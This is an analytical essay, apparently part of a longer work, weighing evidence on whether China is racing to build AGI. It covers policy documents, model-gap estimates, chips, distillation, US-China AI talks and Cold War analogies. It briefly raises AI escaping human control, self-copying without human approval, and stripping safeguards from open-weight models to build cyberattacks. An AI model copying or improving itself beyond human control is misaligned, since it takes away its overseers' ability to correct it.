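Even a government that doubted it could control AGI might hurry to build it if it believed a rival was about to finish first. In the model of two states, the fear of living under a victorious rival justifies racing only if that rival is racing too. Helberg said in 2024 that China was racing. Plans, speeches and budgets are the best public evidence of whether Chinese leaders want AGI, while AI model tests and chip counts suggest how soon Chinese companies could build it.

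### What Chinese planners have written

China's State Council, roughly its cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017, and Americans could read it in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) within a fortnight. They often cite its goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 as proof of a race. According to the ChinAI Archive, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020 and make major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025. The core AI industry's output was to reach 150 billion yuan by 2020 and more than 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) by 2030, but a country could hit all these targets without building AGI.

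The AI Plus initiative, which the State Council set out in detail in August 2025, focuses on putting AI to use. It was modelled on Internet Plus, a 2015 programme to spread the internet through other industries. The Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* gives the AI Plus target as 70 per cent penetration of the economy by 2027, and The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) gives 90 per cent by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in AI Plus.

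China's legislature adopted the current five-year plan, which runs to 2030, in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the previous plan. AGI appears in part of one sentence, where the planners promise to encourage AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI" (EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*).

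Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first mention of AGI in a consequential national policy document. That depends on which documents count, since the 2017 plan listed the same Chinese term among research topics, and in April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing AGI. Like Luong, Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, thinks the Chinese term implies wide usefulness rather than human-like intelligence. She also notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, doesn't mention AGI, and infers that Chinese leaders regard it as worth researching but not urgent.

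The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* concludes instead, from the same half-sentence, that planners who gave so little space to the most important invention in history probably don't understand it. But they may understand the claim that AGI is that important and not believe it.

Two other passages could matter more. In one, the planners say they want to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", a goal they list under brain science. In the other, they promise feasibility studies for extremely large computing clusters. A government might order such studies because it is preparing to build AGI, or because it expects its factories and hospitals to need a lot of computing power.

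China's planners use the language of a crash programme for technologies that foreigners could withhold, not for AGI. They call for "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other such technologies. If China has a Manhattan Project in computing, it is the effort to make advanced chips without foreign help. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the plan also prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, meaning AI, autonomous vehicles and networked information, none of which requires AGI.

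### The companies that name AGI as their goal

Some Chinese companies want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said so publicly. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the final goal. Helberg's claim is true if "China" means these companies.

Chinese developers pursuing AGI have far less money than their American rivals. When Transformer compared them, Zhipu, one of these developers, had raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance.

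A company's aims don't reveal the government's, though the two are partly connected. Charles Sun of Yale argues in the DigiChina forum that the state doesn't tell companies which models to build. Instead, it makes some choices cheaper, through electricity subsidies for data centres that use Chinese chips and a proposed 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in public procurement. A Chinese company can therefore pursue AGI partly at public expense even if the government hasn't decided to pursue it.

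### Whether Chinese leaders are racing

Many specialists on China think the race to AGI is largely an American narrative. The best-known critic of that narrative is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge. His 2017 paper with Cave, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned about the dangers of race rhetoric. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which he also wrote, argues that talk of a contest for a decisive advantage misdescribes what China is doing, and that believing in the race could make it real.

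In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke report that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers don't think AGI is imminent. These advisers see present methods as a promising step towards AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. At the time, China's top leaders hadn't made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think Chinese leaders mainly want AI to help the economy move beyond cheap exports.

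Claims of a Chinese AGI project also predate the evidence for one. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that he was making a sales pitch.

If the contest is over adoption, China is doing well, even in the United States. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most, but American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same volume of text.

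Johnson (2025) disputes this account in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, arguing that Chinese leaders are combining adoption and AGI in one state-directed project rather than choosing between them. He traces the interest in AGI to the 2017 plan. He is right that the two aims are compatible, since a company that sells AI to factories earns money and collects data that it can use for research. But AGI appears in the 2017 plan as a research topic in a very long document, and the targets with dates and sums are about industry.

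China could also be pursuing AGI by a route that Americans don't recognise. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that enlarging language models will produce it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. On that view, some of China's spending on robots is spending on AGI, and an analyst who looks only for giant data centres will miss it. This would be an odd reason for the United States to hurry, though, because if Zhu and Yao are right, American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the wrong method, and if they are wrong, the method Zhu and Yao favour isn't about to produce AGI.

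The more serious worry is that Chinese leaders could change their minds quickly. They have capable companies and plenty of engineers and electricity, and they watch what American companies do. The plan also calls for a national network that would pool computing power. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium explains in the DigiChina forum that it is meant to send work to underused data centres. That helps with everyday use of AI, but much less with training a leading model, which normally takes huge numbers of chips wired closely together. Transformer found no concerted move to centralise computing power for a project of that kind.

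Chinese regulators told new data-centre projects with state funding to use only domestic chips, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026). This policy is hard to reconcile with a race to AGI, because a government in a hurry would let its companies buy the best chips they could get. It better fits a plan to be free of American suppliers in ten years' time.

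The public evidence therefore fits the adoption account better, though much of it comes from a small group of people. For example, much of the Transformer article is based on a paper that its writer and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote together, so the two aren't independent sources. Neither could rule out a secret programme.

A secret Chinese programme to build AGI might leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Chinese AI companies still publish research and give away capable models. If they stopped, that would be a warning sign, particularly if leading researchers and the best chips also moved to one site. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced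 models, though it might do so only to charge more for them.

### Measuring the gap between models

Estimates of the American lead vary widely. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China put it at about three months rather than the often-cited 18, according to HS Today's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*. People measure different things, so a drop between estimates may not mean that China has caught up.

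Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many standard tests into a single score. It then counts the months between the first American model to reach a given score and the first Chinese model to match it. In January 2026 it put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Epoch also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the parameters, and estimated in October 2025 that open models were about three months behind. This is a different measure from the gap between China and the United States, though people sometimes confuse the two because the best open models are now mostly Chinese. Earlier open models that kept the gap small, such as Meta's Llama, were American, and some of the best Chinese models are closed, including ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, the top Chinese model in one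 popular ranking in March 2026.

In that ranking, Arena, people choose between two anonymous answers, and models are rated much as chess federations rate players. The leading American model had 1,503 points and ByteDance's had 1,464. On the chess formula, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Heffernan relays the usual description of the gap as 2.7 per cent, but a percentage means little on a scale with no natural zero. The models are close on this test, but it largely measures how much people like their answers and is much weaker evidence of whether they could do AI research.

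The Institute for Progress estimated in 2026 that the American lead was about 6.5 months. It based this on Epoch's index and on the computing power used for training, of which American companies had roughly 16 times as much as Chinese companies. It calculated that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese companies make up half of that lead through distillation.

Sixteen is four doublings, so these figures imply that each doubling of the American advantage in computing power adds roughly three and a quarter months to the lead, before any copying. If that relation held, the United States would have to go from 16 times China's computing power to 32 times to gain about three more months, and Chinese companies would recover some of that by copying. Export controls can therefore greatly reduce the number of chips China has while putting its best models only a little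 further behind.

### Hacking, where the gap may be smallest

Governments have focused most on cyber capabilities, because those are the most immediately dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated that China is four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. According to Heffernan, the American and British governments jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, and found that it performed significantly below the latest American models.

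In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China gave a more alarming assessment in a joint report. An American AI developer had said publicly in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology considered the Zhipu model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The committees' chairmen concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cyber capabilities.

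A five-month lag does little to refute a claim of six months. The true lag is also longer, because the American model must have existed inside its company for some time before the public heard of it. The finding is compatible with the assessment of Kimi K3, since government testers compared Kimi K3 with the newest American models, while the developer compared Zhipu's model with an American one from the spring.

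The chairmen have a better argument, which doesn't depend on the number. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. While Mythos Preview was the only model of its kind, a company could decide who used it. A five-month lead gives defenders five months to repair their software, and after that it doesn't protect them from hackers using the open model.

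### Chips and electricity

China's best AI chips are further behind than its best models. Heffernan cites an Epoch forecast that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. He also cites an estimate that 26 per cent of the 7-nanometre chips made by SMIC, China's main chip foundry, are usable, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC in Taiwan. With similar designs, SMIC would have to process about three and a half times as much silicon as TSMC for each usable chip. SMIC also can't buy the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need.

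In its 2026 report, the USCC judged that the gap in computing power was still significant, mainly because of American export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). The commissioners also said China hasn't managed to replace Nvidia's CUDA software.

Chinese companies have partly got round the controls by renting Nvidia chips over the internet from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, so a count of the chips inside China understates what they have been able to use. The Commerce Department issued a rule against such renting in the week the report came out.

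China has the advantage in electricity. It added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to Heffernan. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them and using more power. Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would. That may prove true in America, where Morgan Stanley expects data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. In China, chips are the greater limit. Heffernan estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 could use no more than about a tenth of the country's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026.

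If China had good chips, it could probably power them faster than the United States could, which is the strongest reason to expect the gap to close eventually. But if Epoch is right about Huawei, the gap won't close this way before 2030, and Aschenbrenner and the heads of several AI companies expect AGI before then.

### How much progress comes from American models

China's models are months behind even though its chips are years behind. In their report, the House committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to capabilities that its companies extracted from American models. They cite federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fake accounts to harvest the models' answers. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees also worry about American data-labelling companies, which sell training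 data to Chinese developers.

There is good evidence that distillation is common in China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that the practice had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The government encourages distillation mainly to make AI cheap enough for factories, which again fits the view that its goal is AI adoption.

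How much distillation contributes is less certain. Reuters notes that it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do and doesn't remove the need for advanced chips. The Institute for Progress credits it with half of the expected 13-month lead, but better Chinese algorithms, rented chips and training aimed at doing well on the tests could explain part of that difference. Distillation is a standard technique, as Chinese officials say, but American companies object to its use to copy their best models without permission. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot, one of the accused companies, entirely unfounded.

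The House report is careful on some points and loose on others. Uren, for instance, calls it "a bit handwavy" on the specific dangers of using Chinese models. But if its main claim about extraction is right, China's position depends partly on America's, and faster American progress also speeds up China's.

The Institute for Progress figures put China 13 months behind without copying and 6.5 months behind with it. Suppose an American crash programme produces four months of extra progress, and copying still halves the gap. The gap would be 17 months without copying and 8.5 months with it. The programme would therefore extend the American lead by only two months, because it would also move China forward by two. If AGI is dangerous whoever builds it, the programme would bring that danger sooner by speeding up both countries.

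A secret project would leak less, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. This supports Aschenbrenner's insistence on locking down the laboratories, although the companies make money by letting customers query their models. Spies could still steal the model itself, and Chinese companies would learn something from seeing that a method had worked.

Extraction also weakens the case for the fear that prompted the commission's recommendation. *Transcript* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) records that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, told a House hearing in 2025 that DeepSeek's reported use of OpenAI's models showed that Chinese AI still relied on American innovations, which he called a silver lining. Copying alone wouldn't put China ahead, but Chinese laboratories also make their own discoveries. DeepSeek's efficient training methods impressed American engineers in early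 2025, so it would be rash to assume that China can only follow.

### What a lead of months allows

A 6.5-month lead is long enough for a company to test a dangerous model for a few weeks before releasing it, or to give banks and software makers early access so they can fix their weaknesses. OpenAI's 11-day halt in September 2026 would have used less than 6 per cent of that lead, even if China had continued at full speed.

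The US lead over China leaves too little time to solve a hard research problem, or to turn an advantage in software into new weapons before China catches up. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of two years, and the six-month delay he thought might be necessary would use up nearly all of the existing one.

A short lead would matter much more if AI research sped up sharply. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of automated researchers that make progress ten times faster. At that speed, a country that began 6.5 months before its rival would make more than five years of ordinary progress before the rival started. Chips would also matter more, because they would determine how many automated researchers each side could run, and the United States has many more chips. The American lead could therefore be decisive in an intelligence explosion even if it made almost no difference in an ordinary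 race. American leaders would have to decide whether to use the lead to make time for safety work before they knew which kind of race they were in.

All these estimates also concern models that outsiders can test. The models each side runs privately are what matter at the end of a race, and nobody has published a measure of them.

### The missile gap and the German bomb

The United States has misjudged a rival in an arms race before. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Americans feared that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than they did. In 1958 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap". In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four.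 The United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union, but Kennedy's government later ordered about 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway.

The analysts had mostly estimated what Soviet factories could produce, and politicians took this as what they would produce. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. Kuiken and Aschenbrenner invite a similar mistake when they advise Americans to assume a Chinese effort that nobody has seen. A chief executive who tells investors he will build superintelligence may be exaggerating, as Khrushchev was.

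The German bomb program is closer to the present case, because fear of it was the reason for the original Manhattan Project. That fear was reasonable. Scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and many of the physicists who urged the Allies to act were refugees who knew how good their German colleagues were. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and the remaining scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Allied investigators learned this from papers captured in Strasbourg in November 1944.

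The Manhattan Project continued even after it became clear that there was no German bomb to deter. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos when he learned this, but hardly anyone followed him. A crash programme acquires a staff, a budget and new reasons to exist, so an AGI project would probably also survive the discovery that China wasn't racing. Ackman compared an AI pause to letting the Nazis catch up. The Nazis turned out to be nowhere near catching up, though nobody in Washington could have known that in 1942.

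Americans have also underestimated their rivals, so these cases don't show that fears of a rival are usually exaggerated. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

The comparison with Germany fails on capability because German physicists never had a working reactor, whereas Chinese companies have models that American businesses choose to use. A mistake about China could also be harder to reverse than the overestimate of the Soviet Union, which left the United States with more missiles than it needed but still in control of them. If Tegmark is right about AGI, a country that built it because of a false alarm couldn't undo the error. If Aschenbrenner is right, the same is true of a country that ignored a real warning.

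Outsiders also have far better information about Chinese AI than they had about Soviet missiles before spy satellites. They can download a Chinese model and test it the same day, so they are unlikely to make a large mistake about what Chinese companies have released. They could still be badly wrong about unreleased models, or about what Chinese leaders would do if they came to believe that the United States was close to AGI.

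## Whether China would hold back if the United States did

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, repeated the critics' prediction on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes him in its case for talks. Tegmark, by contrast, expects each government to restrain its own companies because neither wants AGI to overthrow it, and he wrote in 2024 that an American race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one.

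The two men are partly talking about different situations. Bessent was describing Chinese leaders as he thinks they are now, while Tegmark had in mind leaders who have understood that they couldn't control AGI. The conditions for restraint also matter. China might hold back whatever the United States did, only if the United States held back too, or only under an agreement that let each side check on the other. Showing that China wouldn't stop alone doesn't show that it would refuse such an agreement.

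### Restraint for China's own reasons

Chinese leaders have the motive that Tegmark describes. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, points out that the Communist Party cares most about staying in power, which a rogue AI could threaten. But it suggests that party leaders worry less about Chinese laboratories, which they believe they have under control, than about an American company rushing to release a dangerous model. Leaders who think this have good reason to want the United States to slow down, but much less reason to slow down themselves.

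Xi has talked about the danger in general terms. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities. That July his premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government published an action plan for governing AI worldwide. Much of the plan concerns sharing infrastructure and data. It also calls for risk assessment and safety standards, but it sets no limit on how capable AI may become. When the organisation opened in 2026, Xi said people must ensure AI is "always under human control".

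That phrase may mean less than Tegmark would like. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has found many different definitions of "loss of control" in China. An official who wants AI to be controllable may mainly want it to obey the party, and may also believe that Chinese engineers will make it do so.

China's binding rules on generative AI have a large gap if the worry is AGI. They exempt systems that a developer doesn't offer to the public, and AGI would exist first inside a laboratory. Companies that do offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content since August 2023, and those whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment. Chinese standards officials listed loss of human control as a risk in a safety framework they updated in September 2025, but the framework is only guidance.

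In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, also signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They agreed to test their models for dangerous behaviour and to be more open about the risks, but did not promise to stop at any particular level of capability. Even if they had, they might have broken that promise under competition, as Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause suggests.

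The best evidence that Beijing could restrain a valuable computing industry comes from outside AI. In 2021 the government banned Bitcoin mining, which uses warehouses full of specialised chips. China had recently had most of the world's mining capacity, and the United States soon took the lead. Chinese officials accepted this, without waiting for an American ban, because they thought mining wasted electricity and threatened their control of finance. But the ban was hard to enforce. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that by early 2022 about a fifth of the world's mining was again taking place in China, much of it covertly. Beijing also never thought that mining would determine which country dominated the world, so it lost little by giving up the lead.

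### What Chinese experts say

Some prominent Chinese scientists want restraint. In March 2024 Andrew Yao and several colleagues met Western researchers in Beijing and agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval. Yao also signed FLI's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, as did Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed FLI's 2023 letter.

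Others reject the idea. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, answered the 2023 letter by arguing that failing to develop AI would be the greatest insecurity (不发展才是最大的不安全). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that observers had linked Anthropic's proposal for a pause to the company's plans to sell shares. American opponents of a slowdown make the same complaint, but a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it.

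Chinese leaders can hear the argument for restraint from these scientists, whom they know and respect, and don't have to take it from Americans. It's much harder to tell whether the argument has affected the leaders' plans.

### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a useful start, but neither side had to give up a capability it wanted, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war on his behalf.

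The second Trump administration began its own talks after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry had confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI. According to a commentary from Fudan University (2026), the long-term prospects for cooperation "remain promising".

At the end of August, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster set out terms for an AI dialogue with the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* reports that officials often use the account to signal their thinking. The terms were that the two sides agree on what counts as a genuine security threat and what is only technological competition, and that the United States prove that any rules would bind American companies.

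The Center for American Progress argued that the United States had mostly met the second condition, because several state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require outside audits from 2028. This assessment is generous, given that the audits are more than a year away and the federal government's arrangements with AI companies are secret. The first condition is even harder to meet, since American officials consider chip controls a matter of security, whereas Chinese officials see them as an attempt to win the AI race.

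The same post mentioned joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that "could genuinely cause serious harm". This is the closest thing to a public Chinese offer of mutual restraint, although it comes from a social media account and doesn't specify which capabilities would qualify.

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported exchanges on AI during trade talks just before Xi's visit to Washington in September. After the visit, each government published its own account. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with the same purpose and a similar channel. The two passages, printed in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ in little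 besides the name. Trump claimed that Xi liked his new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and it kept using its own.

Neither passage mentions slowing down, limits or inspections. Before the summit, the Center for American Progress had asked for five things. The presidents delivered two of them, the emergency channel and a date for further talks. They don't appear to have defined what counts as a genuine security threat, promised to publish research on controlling AI, or jointly declared that they feared losing control of it.

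Bessent later described a broader agenda, saying the talks could cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and ways to keep cyber and biological weapons from non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about the two sides' differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

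### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected. Xi went ahead with the meeting and said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This fits Anthropic's view that the United States can press China on chips and talk to it about safety at the same time. But talks require little of China, and its leaders may be willing to discuss incidents with the United States despite the chip restrictions and still refuse to let US inspectors into Chinese data centres.

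The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz. Nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

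Trump said on the same day that the United States and China could develop safeguards together, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins." Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). He is probably right. If so, no American president has offered restraint, and Chinese leaders have had no chance to respond to such an offer.

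By early December, neither government appeared to have published an agreed text from the November round of the dialogue. Trump and Xi planned to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

Chinese officials also have to consider who comes after Trump. An article in *Foreign Affairs* reports a tacit consensus in Beijing that American hostility will return when he leaves office, if not before. Officials who believe this will value an agreement less if it depends on Trump's goodwill. Americans similarly worry that a Chinese leader could cancel a pause as easily as he ordered it.

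### Whether American racing provokes Chinese racing

Tegmark's claim that an American race virtually guarantees a Chinese one is hard to test, because the United States never set up the programme he warned about. There is better evidence that Chinese leaders respond to American and British achievements. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, beat the world's best Go player at a match in China. The State Council issued its national AI plan two months later, though officials had started work on it before the match. The Politburo gave its instruction to attach importance to AGI five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

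China seems to respond less to talk. The commission called for an AGI Manhattan Project in November 2024, and two months later Trump joined the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as they announced a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. The Chinese government's main AI policy in the summer of 2025 focused on using AI in factories and hospitals. "Virtually guarantees" was therefore too strong, at least for a race that consists of speeches and private spending, though a secret American project with military backing would be far more alarming.

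China has reacted differently to attempts to hold it back. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators agree that further American controls would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. An expert quoted in Global Times' *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* said the same in 2025. State media would say this even if it were false, because they want the controls lifted. But the government's order to use domestic chips in state-funded data centres suggests that Chinese leaders are serious about self-sufficiency. A separate chip industry would make it easier for China to race to AGI later, though building one doesn't in itself amount to racing.

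The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of about 80 people from government, research and industry at the US Capitol. Several participants argued that companies were driving the race and that governments were mostly reacting. FLI helped organise and pay for the meeting, so it isn't independent support for FLI's position. If those participants are right, American restraint would remove the achievements that Chinese companies try to match, but those companies would still be competing with one another.

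China doesn't always copy its rivals, as its nuclear history shows. For half a century it kept a few hundred warheads at most, while the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands. Chinese leaders thought a small force was enough to deter an attack. Around 2020 they decided that their security required joining the race, and by 2025 China had about 600 warheads.

### What simulations can show

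Researchers have also studied AI races through role-playing games. In the best-documented one, Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies, choose what to research, and negotiate as their systems become more powerful. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Players often reached international agreements, but the agreements were fragile, and good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. The paper relies on facilitators' observations, so it can't give a reliable figure for how often cooperation held.

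Laboratory experiments have produced such figures for much simpler games. In 1992 the economist Russell Cooper and three colleagues had American students play a version of the assurance game for small sums of money. When the students couldn't communicate, almost no pairs reached the outcome that was best for both. When one player could announce a plan beforehand, about half did. When both could, about nine in ten did, even though the announcements weren't binding.

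This is mildly encouraging for diplomacy, and suggests that an American announcement would achieve less than a joint one. But the students knew exactly what every outcome was worth, whereas American and Chinese leaders don't, and they may not be playing an assurance game.

A game's result also depends on the rules its designers choose. Players learn that racing is foolish if the rules make AGI likely to escape, and they learn to race if the rules let the winner dominate. The person playing Xi has usually never worked for the Chinese government and won't lose power if the game goes badly. Simulations therefore can't show what the Politburo would do, but they are useful for finding problems that planners have overlooked, such as what happens to a treaty when a company steals a model.

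### The hydrogen bomb

The United States has previously debated whether to hold back from a decisive weapon. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer met to advise the Atomic Energy Commission on whether to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present opposed it.

Six of them thought the United States should never build the weapon. They argued that an American programme wouldn't stop the Soviet Union from starting its own, and that the existing atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who cheated, even without inspectors. In January 1950 President Truman decided to go ahead, and the United States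 tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a less powerful design in August 1953 and a fully fledged one in 1955.

Andrei Sakharov, who did more than anyone to design the Soviet bomb, did not think American restraint would have made a difference. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, already understood what the weapon could do, and that nothing would have dissuaded them. He believed they would have taken an American halt as a trick or as a sign of stupidity or weakness, and either way would have pressed on to exploit it. Sakharov had joined the project in 1948, more than a year before the American debate.

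Sakharov's judgment is the best historical evidence for the critics. He had become a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize, so he had no obvious reason to favour the American hawks. But he was judging Stalin's government, and he had been a physicist in his twenties with no part in its decisions. China's leaders today aren't Stalin, although Americans who want to race might say that relying on this difference would put their country's future at risk.

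The case is also a poor match for Tegmark's argument, because Stalin had no reason to fear that a hydrogen bomb would escape his control. His choice shows what a government may do about a weapon it expects to control, so it is relevant to AGI only if Chinese leaders expect to control AGI too. They may well expect that, whether or not they are right.

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have delayed developing the hydrogen bomb even if the Soviet Union had carried on, because it had a large stock of atomic bombs and could have caught up after a Soviet test. His argument applies to AGI only if the country in second place would have time to respond, and Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion to leave no such time.

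### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme and asked for nothing in return. He did so because germ weapons were unreliable on a battlefield and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. He also didn't want to show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. His decision was close to the restraint Tegmark expects, in which a government gives something up because having it makes the country less safe.

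In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but had no system of inspections. Within about two years Soviet leaders had created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly developed them. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

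The Soviet biological weapons program is harder for Tegmark to explain than the hydrogen bomb. Soviet scientists worked on plague and smallpox even though a contagious disease is one of the few weapons that could spread back to the country that released it. Their leaders presumably thought they could manage the danger. A government that trusts its own precautions can build a technology even when it knows the technology might escape.

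American restraint didn't reassure Moscow either. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head before he moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were secretly continuing their own program. That belief was convenient, but without inspections nobody could disprove it.

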